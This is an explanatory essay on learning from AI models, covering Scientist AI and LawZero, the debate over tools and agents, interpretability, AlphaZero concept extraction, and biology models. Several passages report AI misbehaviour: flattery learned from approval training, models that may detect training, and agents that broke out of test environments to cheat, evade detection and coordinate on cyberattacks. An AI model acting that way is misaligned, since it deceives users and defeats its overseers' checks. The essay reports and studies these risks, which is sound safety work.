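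Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicted the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

Scientist AI could also suggest the experiments that should reduce its uncertainty most, and people could choose whether to run them. For example, an animal test might come out positive nine times in ten if the chemical builds up in the body, but only one time in ten if it breaks down in the pipes. A positive result would raise the estimated chance of harm from 12.7% to about 32%, and a negative result would lower it to about 3%.

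Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing it well takes a large network. A Go program can practise on games it generates from the rules, and the inference machine could likewise practise on examples generated by the world model. But researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields. The average also covers only the theories the system has found. If the chemical does its damage in some way that neither theory describes, the figure of 12.7% is wrong, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories to consider, which would at least keep it from overlooking ideas people have already had.

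For human understanding, the theories matter more than the final probability. A councillor who hears only "12.7%" has an oracle's answer. If she can also read the two theories, she can ask what evidence supports each one and whether a filter would solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an explanation in as much depth as they like. But they expect that the inference machine's direct answer will often be more precise than the explanation, and that people mostly won't be able to interpret how the machine reached it. Scientist AI would therefore still contain an oracle, and a busy council might use its number without reading the theories.

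Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Much of what it has published so far is theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument that the design is safe, but they only set requirements for preparing the training data, an essential stage, and don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

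LawZero researchers have also experimented on existing language models. They disturbed a model's activations while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence that was. The models usually identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembled a technique that developers use only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signs to recognise that it is being trained. That would be a problem for anyone judging a model by its behaviour in training.

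Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends independent verification and operational controls even for this role. A good guardrail could prevent disasters, but this use is task-performing because the guardrail can block an action without anyone learning why the action was dangerous.

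### Why a system that only predicts might be safer

In its simplest form, the safety argument is that a system cannot choose its words for their effect on a reader if it takes no account of that effect. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that developers train chatbots on human approval, and that people often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear over text that is true. Chatbots learn to flatter as a result. A system built only to model the world is not rewarded for pleasing its readers, so its training does not encourage flattery.

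A system that ignored the effects of its own answers would be a poor adviser. If a government publishes a forecast that petrol will run out, drivers will fill their tanks and petrol will run out. A forecast of plenty will keep drivers calm and also come true. Since both forecasts would be accurate, accuracy alone does not determine which one the system should give. Worse, a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

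One solution in the 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the system's influence, but the answer may be wrong once drivers see the forecast. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had developed a more practical solution. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own outputs, but developers never train it on those effects. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward or select versions according to what happened after people used their predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*. In the petrol example, the predictor would estimate what would follow each forecast, and a separate program would choose between the forecasts using rules that people had written and could inspect. The predictor would account for its influence on drivers without ever having been rewarded for using it.

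Goals could also come from the training data. People write to persuade, sell, threaten and deceive, and a network that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. LawZero's remedy is to label the data by source. The system would read that a certain blogger wrote on a certain date that red wine prevents heart disease, rather than reading the claim alone, and it would have to work out why the blogger wrote it. Perhaps the claim is true, or perhaps a wine company paid for the post. A user could then ask how likely the claim is to be true, instead of what a blogger would probably say about it.

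A system that predicts people well must be able to model plans and lies. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that GPT-3 was good at imitating agents although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern also expects any highly capable tool to contain its own procedures for searching and planning, which might find dangerous strategies. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can model an agent without being one, just as a detective can work out how a thief got into a house without becoming a thief.

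To show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous aims, they prove an upper limit on the probability:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly generated predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, hypothetically, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which gives no information.

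Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because a predictor could cause a major disaster only by giving many wrong answers that all fit together, which is very unlikely by chance. They think C is small because training contains no signal that favours such a pattern. The claim about C is hard to accept without experiments, because training turns a random network into one that can forecast the behaviour of skilled strategists, and what the network learns in order to do this might make coordinated deception much more likely than it was at the start. LawZero would have to train such predictors and measure how they behave.

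The limit also doesn't cover the dangers from mistakes caused by too little data, people using a truthful predictor to do harm, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which would be missing from its written explanations.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. The program queries the predictor for what a skilled person would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the predicted action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The predictor needs no memory or goals of its own, because the program supplies both. The 2025 paper describes this loop and warns that people might build it without meaning to create an agent.

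The post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI planning tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone she could hire, so an honest answer could be to put the AI in charge.

Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to check the answers and withhold any that seemed too dangerous. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. It also works only if people install it, and someone who wants a powerful agent may choose not to. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures are not enough without regulation and international treaties.

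Microscope AI is somewhat better protected, because people get findings from it rather than a service that a program can call thousands of times an hour. But the network they study is still a predictor, and anyone who obtained its weights could put it in the same loop.

An agent built this way may still be safer than one trained through trial and error, because an inspector can read its goal in the program instead of having to look for it in the weights. This advantage depends on the predictor being honest, since a dishonest one could pursue a different goal.

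### Whether agents will win anyway

Even if predictors are safer, people may not choose them. Gwern argues that people will choose agents because agents give them what they actually want. For example, a driver wants to be driven to her destination rather than given good advice about the route.

Human approval also limits speed. If people's decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast. If they take up a tenth, the limit is ten times as fast. The better AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the people whose approval slows it down.

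Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next, which makes its learning more efficient. It can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so with enough training the best agent should always do at least as well as the best tool. This last point is about ability, not trust, since an agent with bad goals is still dangerous when it only gives advice. Some of the learning advantages also do not require an agent. Scientist AI would choose informative experiments too, although it might learn more slowly if people had to run them.

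Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as checking a system for flaws before release. He had not given up on microscopes entirely, because AI researchers might one day care more about understanding their systems than about beating each other on benchmarks. Hubinger added that a coalition far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time.

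By 2026 agents had clearly won commercially. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to business sense, since users want agents. But people also had more reason that year to want an alternative. Bengio's September essay discusses incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together toward goals nobody had set, including cyberattacks. Gwern had conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but not that they would remove the pressure to use them.

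The competitiveness objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that microscopes will replace agents, but a much weaker reason not to use microscopes at all. Developers train a model to predict before they train it to act, so every company that sells an agent has already made a predictor. Researchers could study that predictor, or the finished agent, while the company kept selling the agent. This would take researchers' time and computing power. It would not give people the safety of a world without agents, but they could still gain the knowledge stored in the networks.

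### Olah's curve

How much people can learn this way depends on whether interpretability still works on the most capable models. Hubinger describes a graph that Olah liked to use, with a model's capability along the bottom and the ease of understanding it up the side. The line starts high, falls, rises again and finally drops:

- Very simple models are easy to understand. A formula that predicts a house's price from its size and age has two numbers to explain.
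- Somewhat larger models are confusing. Olah thinks they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and fall back on muddled substitutes.
- More capable models have clearer concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
- Beyond roughly human ability, the concepts may stay sharp but become alien to people.

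If Olah is right, microscopes will work best on models that know about as much as people do, and will start to fail when the models know more. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from machines that have surpassed people. Hubinger thinks this decline may disappear if researchers have AI systems to help them look inside the model. They might then be able to identify an alien concept, but they would understand it only if the AI could explain it in terms they could follow.

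The curve is a conjecture, and language models soon complicated it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when the company's researchers looked inside language models, the great majority of neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The researchers later found combinations of neurons that stood for single concepts, such as hedging or hesitating. They found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3%. Checking 30 million concepts at one minute each would take a person about 250 working years. Anthropic therefore has AI systems label the concepts, so people depend on one AI system to learn what is inside another.

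Hubinger reports that many people in AI safety doubted that very strong interpretability was possible. Olah believed that researchers could in principle translate a whole network into code that people could understand, if they were willing to examine every neuron. But he conceded that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A person could understand any given line and still have little idea what the whole program would do.

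Interpretability may also come too late. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. In one of its exercises, a team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

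Most of these doubts matter more for safety than for learning. To certify that a model has no dangerous goals, researchers have to be confident about the parts they have not read, because such a goal could depend on a single concept they missed. But a chemist who finds one new rule in a model about how molecules bind can test it in her laboratory and teach it to her students, even if the other 97% of the model remains unexplained.

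## Extracting what a model has learned and teaching it to people

To learn a new rule from a model, a chemist has to find the rule inside the network and then understand it. The most complete attempt at both steps comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have. They then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

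### What machines know and people don't

Schut and colleagues use M for all of a machine's knowledge and H for all human knowledge. Both include concepts and the abilities that come with them. M ∩ H is the knowledge they share, H − M is the knowledge only people have, and M − H is the knowledge only the machine has.

The overlap in chess is large. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in its network. The best-known example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. Once people understand why such a move works, that knowledge passes from M − H into the overlap.

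To see whether AlphaZero had chess knowledge of this kind, Schut and colleagues ran positions from its games and grandmasters' games through its network. They counted how many independent directions the activations covered, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that chooses moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions did not vary more in AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions came from how the network processed them.

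These counts suggest that AlphaZero's play contains something human play lacks, but they can't show whether it is useful. They also measure H by what grandmasters have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but avoid, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent, would look unique to AlphaZero.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a different chess network. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which make its play stronger. This fits Olah's guess that the concepts of very capable models become alien to people, although the deeper layers may just hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

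### Finding a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search program then uses these suggestions to explore a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a plan lasting several moves, so they needed both the network and the search.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Any idea that explains the disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

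For each position, the search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it judged to be worse. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might mean nothing. For the rest, they recorded the network's activations after each move. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations that stands for one idea the network uses. It is a list of numbers, v, that solves this problem:

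minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a worse line. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, which gives each position a score for the concept. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every step. ‖v‖₁, called the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Minimizing it pushes most of those numbers to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

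In a made-up example, a network has three activations. The chosen line must score at least 2 more than the alternative, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy the inequality without meaning anything.

| Step | Activations, chosen line | Activations, worse line | Scores with v = (1, 0, 0) | Scores with v = (0, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 2) | 5 and 3 | −8 and −10 |
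| 2 | (6, 2, 4) | (4, 3, 4) | 6 and 4 | −12 and −14 |

Both candidates separate the two lines, but the method picks the first because its L1 norm is 1, while the second's is 4. The first vector implies that AlphaZero's plan increases whatever the first activation measures. AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 activations, so many different vectors could separate one pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the chosen line with several worse lines that branched off at different points, which left fewer vectors that fit.

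For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations. This assumption has worked well in many networks, but the method would miss any idea that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

This procedure produces many vectors, and some describe only a quirk of one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered the vectors by whether another player could learn the concept. They searched for other positions where the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line and used these as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

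The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers looked for the latest version that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the puzzles. This student could play chess but apparently did not know the concept. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and a short course of the puzzles had as much effect as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This teaching test filtered out 97.6% of the concepts.

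The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

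The surviving concepts do not come with names or explanations. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

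In another puzzle for the same concept, White instead offers a pawn near its own king to open up the board. Schut and colleagues admit it is hard to say exactly what the two plans have in common. They describe the concept loosely as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and link it to familiar ideas such as gaining space. So they could find the concept and teach it to a network before they could explain it.

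### Teaching four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed the players AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, but never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Finally, the players tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds.

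| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The last figure is an inference. The 2025 paper gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but it also lists his gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. The 44% that Schut and colleagues reported in 2023 also fits 7 of 16. He therefore solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

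They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. That seems too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors instead of seven, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement but makes luck a more plausible explanation.

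The cause of the improvement is less clear because the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned from the first round that the puzzles called for strange, quiet moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. In their experiment on networks, they addressed the same problem by training some student networks on random positions. They could have done something similar with people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then testing everyone on the concept puzzles.

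A "correct" answer also just meant that the player chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is probably good, but another move might be nearly as good. A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. Moving the black pawn in the bishop puzzle would have been a better test. The queen sacrifice fails after that change, so a grandmaster who still played it would seem to have picked up AlphaZero's habits without understanding the plan.

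The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. They called ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one explained how a queen move would stop an enemy knight and prepare a later pawn advance. The study is therefore good evidence that the best human players can follow some of a superhuman program's ideas, and weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts the method extracted. The four participants were among the strongest chess players in the world, and Schut and colleagues expect that other people may need to be taught differently.

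### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Ideas extracted from a model are easier to test in chess than in science, because AlphaZero is already known to play well and a player can try its ideas on the board. A scientist must also find out whether an extracted idea is true of the world. Thomas McGrath, who co-wrote the chess study, has since joined Goodfire, the company that traced an Alzheimer's model's predictions to the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood.

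A company called Prima Mente trained the model, Pleiades, on human DNA and on *methylation*, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. The company then used the model to predict who had Alzheimer's disease in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) reports that the researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

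The researchers first trained simple programs to predict a DNA fragment's methylation and length from Pleiades' activations. The programs could recover both, so the activations contained this information, but the model might not have been using it. To find out what the model relied on, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

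The researchers then built a classifier without Pleiades that a person can read. They took seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. They kept the 11 most consistently useful of these 2,478 candidates. They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, alongside similar classifiers built from other signals. A score of 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

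| What the simple classifier used | Score on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are so wide that fragment length might be only slightly better than guessing, and the test cannot establish that it beats methylation. The classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), so the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' and this broke up the DNA, a model could learn to detect the difference in storage time. The separate group of patients makes this less likely but does not rule it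 out.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents the work as a success for a customer, Prima Mente, which needed to narrow down the signals its model might be using before testing them and seeking regulatory approval. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, in which Goodfire invites companies to request access, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The research post more cautiously describes the work as an early proof of concept and says that tests on larger groups are under way.

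Thousands of features of a blood sample might be related to Alzheimer's, and looking inside Pleiades gave biologists a reason to examine one they had mostly ignored, fragment length. They can now measure it without the model and investigate why short fragments might be associated with the disease. Nobody can yet explain this possible association, so people have gained a promising hypothesis and a small amount of predictive ability.

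Other groups want to automate the search. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from models trained on clinical data, translates the features into standard medical codes and evaluates whether they could lead to discoveries. This could give doctors far more candidates than they could find by hand, but they would still have to decide which ones to test and then learn from the results.

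### The tree of life in a DNA model

Researchers can check whether these tools find something already known before using them to look for something new. Goodfire tried this with Evo 2, a model that learned to predict DNA sequences from organisms across all of life. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), the model was the largest fully open AI model in biology when it first came out in February 2025.

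Evo 2 seems to have learned how species are related without being given a family tree. Goodfire took DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria, averaged the model's activations for each species, and treated each average as a point in space. The points seemed to lie along a curved surface. Distances along that surface had a correlation of 0.78 with distances on the accepted evolutionary tree, where 1 would be a perfect match. Goodfire then trained a simple transformation to pick out the directions that carried this information, which raised the correlation to 0.98, even for branches of the tree left out of the training.

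*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat this work in four and a half days on one graphics processor, found the same pattern, but much weaker. Across 2,458 species, distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.379 with evolutionary distance, and the trained transformation raised this to 0.504. A correlation of 0.504 means that one measure accounts for about 25% of the variation in the other, compared with about 96% for a correlation of 0.98. The real gap is probably larger, because the 0.504 was calculated on the same species used for training.

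The most likely reason is a difference in the data. The replication took its species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may have covered some branches of the tree much better than others. Goodfire had not published its full species list or all of its settings, so nobody could repeat the analysis exactly. Evo 2's activations do contain information about ancestry, but outsiders have not confirmed that the tree is nearly as clear as Goodfire reported.

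Even a perfect correlation would not show that Evo 2 had learned how species evolved. Related species have similar DNA, so a model that gives similar DNA similar activations will place them close together whether or not it uses ancestry. Goodfire tried to rule this out, but species also differ in overall features of their DNA, such as how often each of the four letters appears, and these differences partly follow the evolutionary tree. To test whether the model uses the tree, researchers could change a species' position on the surface and check whether the model's predictions change as its new place in the tree would suggest.

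Some related models seem not to have learned the tree. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tested models trained on proteins and found that they consistently failed to recover evolutionary relationships, although they did well on standard tasks. The paper did not test Evo 2, so it does not contradict Goodfire's finding, but it shows that a model can predict well without learning these relationships.

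The tree of life is in M ∩ H because biologists already knew it. Finding it gives them some confidence in the method but teaches them nothing about evolution. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes a later, similar search inside scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The search found a compact structure that follows how blood cells develop, and the project turned it into a separate program that is competitive with existing methods. The outline of blood-cell development was also already known, but the program is a step toward something people can use, because biologists can run and inspect it without scGPT.

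### When the model has no explanation to give

Extraction can only find what a model has learned. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that many accurate models have never learned the mechanisms scientists are looking for. It cites a study of AI models trained on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when researchers looked inside, they found no sign of Newton's laws. Someone trying to discover gravity by studying such a model would have failed, however good their tools were.

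Attempts to extract what biology models have learned have had mixed results. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have recovered well-established concepts from protein models, such as the sites where other molecules attach. But in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity, researchers found patterns that mostly reflect which genes tend to be active together. Genes can be active together because one controls the other, or because something else controls both. A biologist who wants to change a cell needs to know which, but these models do not yet predict the effects of altering a gene better than simpler methods do.

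Geneformer has still been useful. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how researchers used it to simulate deleting genes, which suggested treatment targets for a disease of the heart muscle. Laboratory experiments then supported these targets. A model that lacks a correct account of causes can therefore provide valuable clues, as long as someone tests them.

Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that researchers should train models to organise their knowledge around reusable mechanisms from the start. They are right that nobody can extract a mechanism from a model that never learned one. But this limitation is less serious for Goodfire's purpose, since it uses these tools to choose what to test next. Fragment length is worth investigating whether or not Pleiades has learned the mechanism behind it. The planetary models suggest that many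 extracted findings will be like Kepler's laws, true patterns that people still have to explain.

This also affects what people can learn from microscope AI. They would get the best regularities a powerful predictor had found, but these could fall well short of an explanation.

### What Go professionals learned

Go professionals have learned from AI on a much larger scale than in the chess and biology research, mostly by studying the moves that programs play and recommend, without having to extract knowledge from inside networks. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one a superhuman Go program would have played, and estimated how much each choice changed the player's chance of winning. Professionals began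 to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these new moves became better.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analyzed 750,990 moves from the years around the public release of one such program. They found that professionals improved most early in the game. The players made fewer mistakes, and their worst mistakes became smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones, perhaps because they were more willing to use the program or had fewer habits to give up.

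Neither study was an experiment, and other things may have changed in those years, including how professionals trained. But the timing strongly suggests that AI contributed to the improvement. The studies also cover games that professionals played without a program's help, so the players had kept what they learned, unlike the students who copied answers from a chatbot.

Professional Go players might have kept their improvement by memorising moves. The first moves of a game recur often, so a professional can memorise the openings a program plays most often, which could explain the large improvement in early play. The new moves that Shin and colleagues counted don't rule out memorisation, because a player could have copied a move from a program that no human had played before.

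Still, memorising is unlikely to explain everything. Go has so many possible positions that most games soon reach a new one. A player who has only memorised an opening won't know how to continue when her opponent plays an unexpected move. To benefit from the opening, she has to know roughly what its moves were meant to achieve.

One of the best-known changes in professional Go shows the difference between copying a move and understanding it. Players used to think it was a mistake to invade an opponent's corner very early in the game, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Programs did it often and won. A professional can copy the invasion without knowing why it is good, but copying won't teach her when to avoid it. If she has learned that the wall is usually worth less than people believed, she can also work out when it is worth more, for example when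 the opponent already has stones nearby that work well with it, and decide not to invade.

Researchers could test this directly by showing professionals positions where the program's usual move is wrong because of one misplaced stone, and asking them to choose a move and explain it. They could also use game records to check how well players did just after an opponent left a familiar sequence. If the improvement disappeared at that point, it probably came from memory.

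Go professionals had better conditions for learning than the four chess grandmasters, who had limited time to study a few dozen puzzles. The professionals could spend years with the programs, try their own ideas and see immediately how a program would counter them. Schut and colleagues suggest similarly letting chess players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply, so they can find out why their choice was worse.

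## AI systems as teachers and explainers

A chess player can see from AlphaZero's reply to her move that her idea fails, but she has to work out the reason herself. A language model could discuss the reason with her. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose using this ability to teach people what capable models have learned. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. The paper defines *agentic interpretability* as a method in which the model takes the initiative in explaining over many turns of conversation, and uses its estimate of what the user knows to help the user understand the model better.

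### A model that explains itself

Suppose an editor wants to know what a language model counts as a good summary. If she simply asks, it will probably mention clarity and accuracy, which tells her very little. Agentic interpretability has three components that would get her further:

- *Proactive assistance*: the model notices that all her guesses are about length, and shows her a long summary that it rates highly, although she never asked for one.
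- *Multi-turn interaction*: she revises her guess, the model finds a summary that the new guess gets wrong, and they continue from there.
- *A mutual mental model*: the model keeps track of what she has understood and where she is confused, while she gets better at predicting its ratings.

The model's information about the editor may be only the conversation so far, or it may include an explicit record of what she does and does not know. Kim and colleagues argue that good teaching needs some such information, because without it the model must either guess what she needs or explain everything at length. They also value the editor's understanding of the model in its own right, because it helps people keep up as models become more capable.

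The search for concept vectors in AlphaZero used a different kind of method, which Kim and colleagues call *inspective*. Researchers examined the network's activations, so the method did not depend on the network being helpful. Inspection can also aim to be complete, whereas a conversation may miss an important part of the model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore think inspection is better for safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, and conversation for teaching.

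Researchers could switch off part of a network while asking the model what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues call this "open-model surgery".

### Starting from what the learner knows

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can manage with guidance. He called this range the *zone of proximal development*. For a child who can add 23 and 45 but gets stuck on 27 and 45, the zone includes carrying the one but not long division.

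The Hechinger Report describes an experiment, reported in 2026, with an AI tutor that chose each student's programming problems to keep them in this zone. Those students did better on the final exam of a five-month course than students who worked through a fixed sequence. The tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, put the difference at six to nine months of extra schooling, but said the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

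A concept that no human has is likely to lie well outside everyone's zone. The model would have to find a series of steps that leads to it, each within reach of someone who has taken the previous one. Some concepts may have no such series, such as an idea that makes sense only to a player who can calculate millions of positions.

### New words for machine concepts

Concepts without names are hard to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts, so they need new words, or *neologisms*, to communicate. For example, the word "good" could mislead an editor, because the model's concept of a good summary may differ from hers. A separate word for the model's concept would let her ask about it without confusing it with her own.

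*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to add such words. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers gave Gemma, a small Google model, a new word with its own embedding, and trained only that embedding on 2,100 examples. Each example contained a question, a request for an answer that showed the new word's concept, one answer that did and one that did not. Training adjusted the embedding until the word made Gemma favour answers that showed the concept.

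The researchers measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour toward the behaviour in the examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score in the examples − usual score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for one concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which works out to about two sentences per answer. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the method closed an average of 92% of the gap. It did worst at making answers longer, where it closed only 36%.

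Gemma could also describe what its new words meant to some extent, although nobody had trained it on definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, it compared those answers to "a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues checked these descriptions by using them in the request in place of the new word. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

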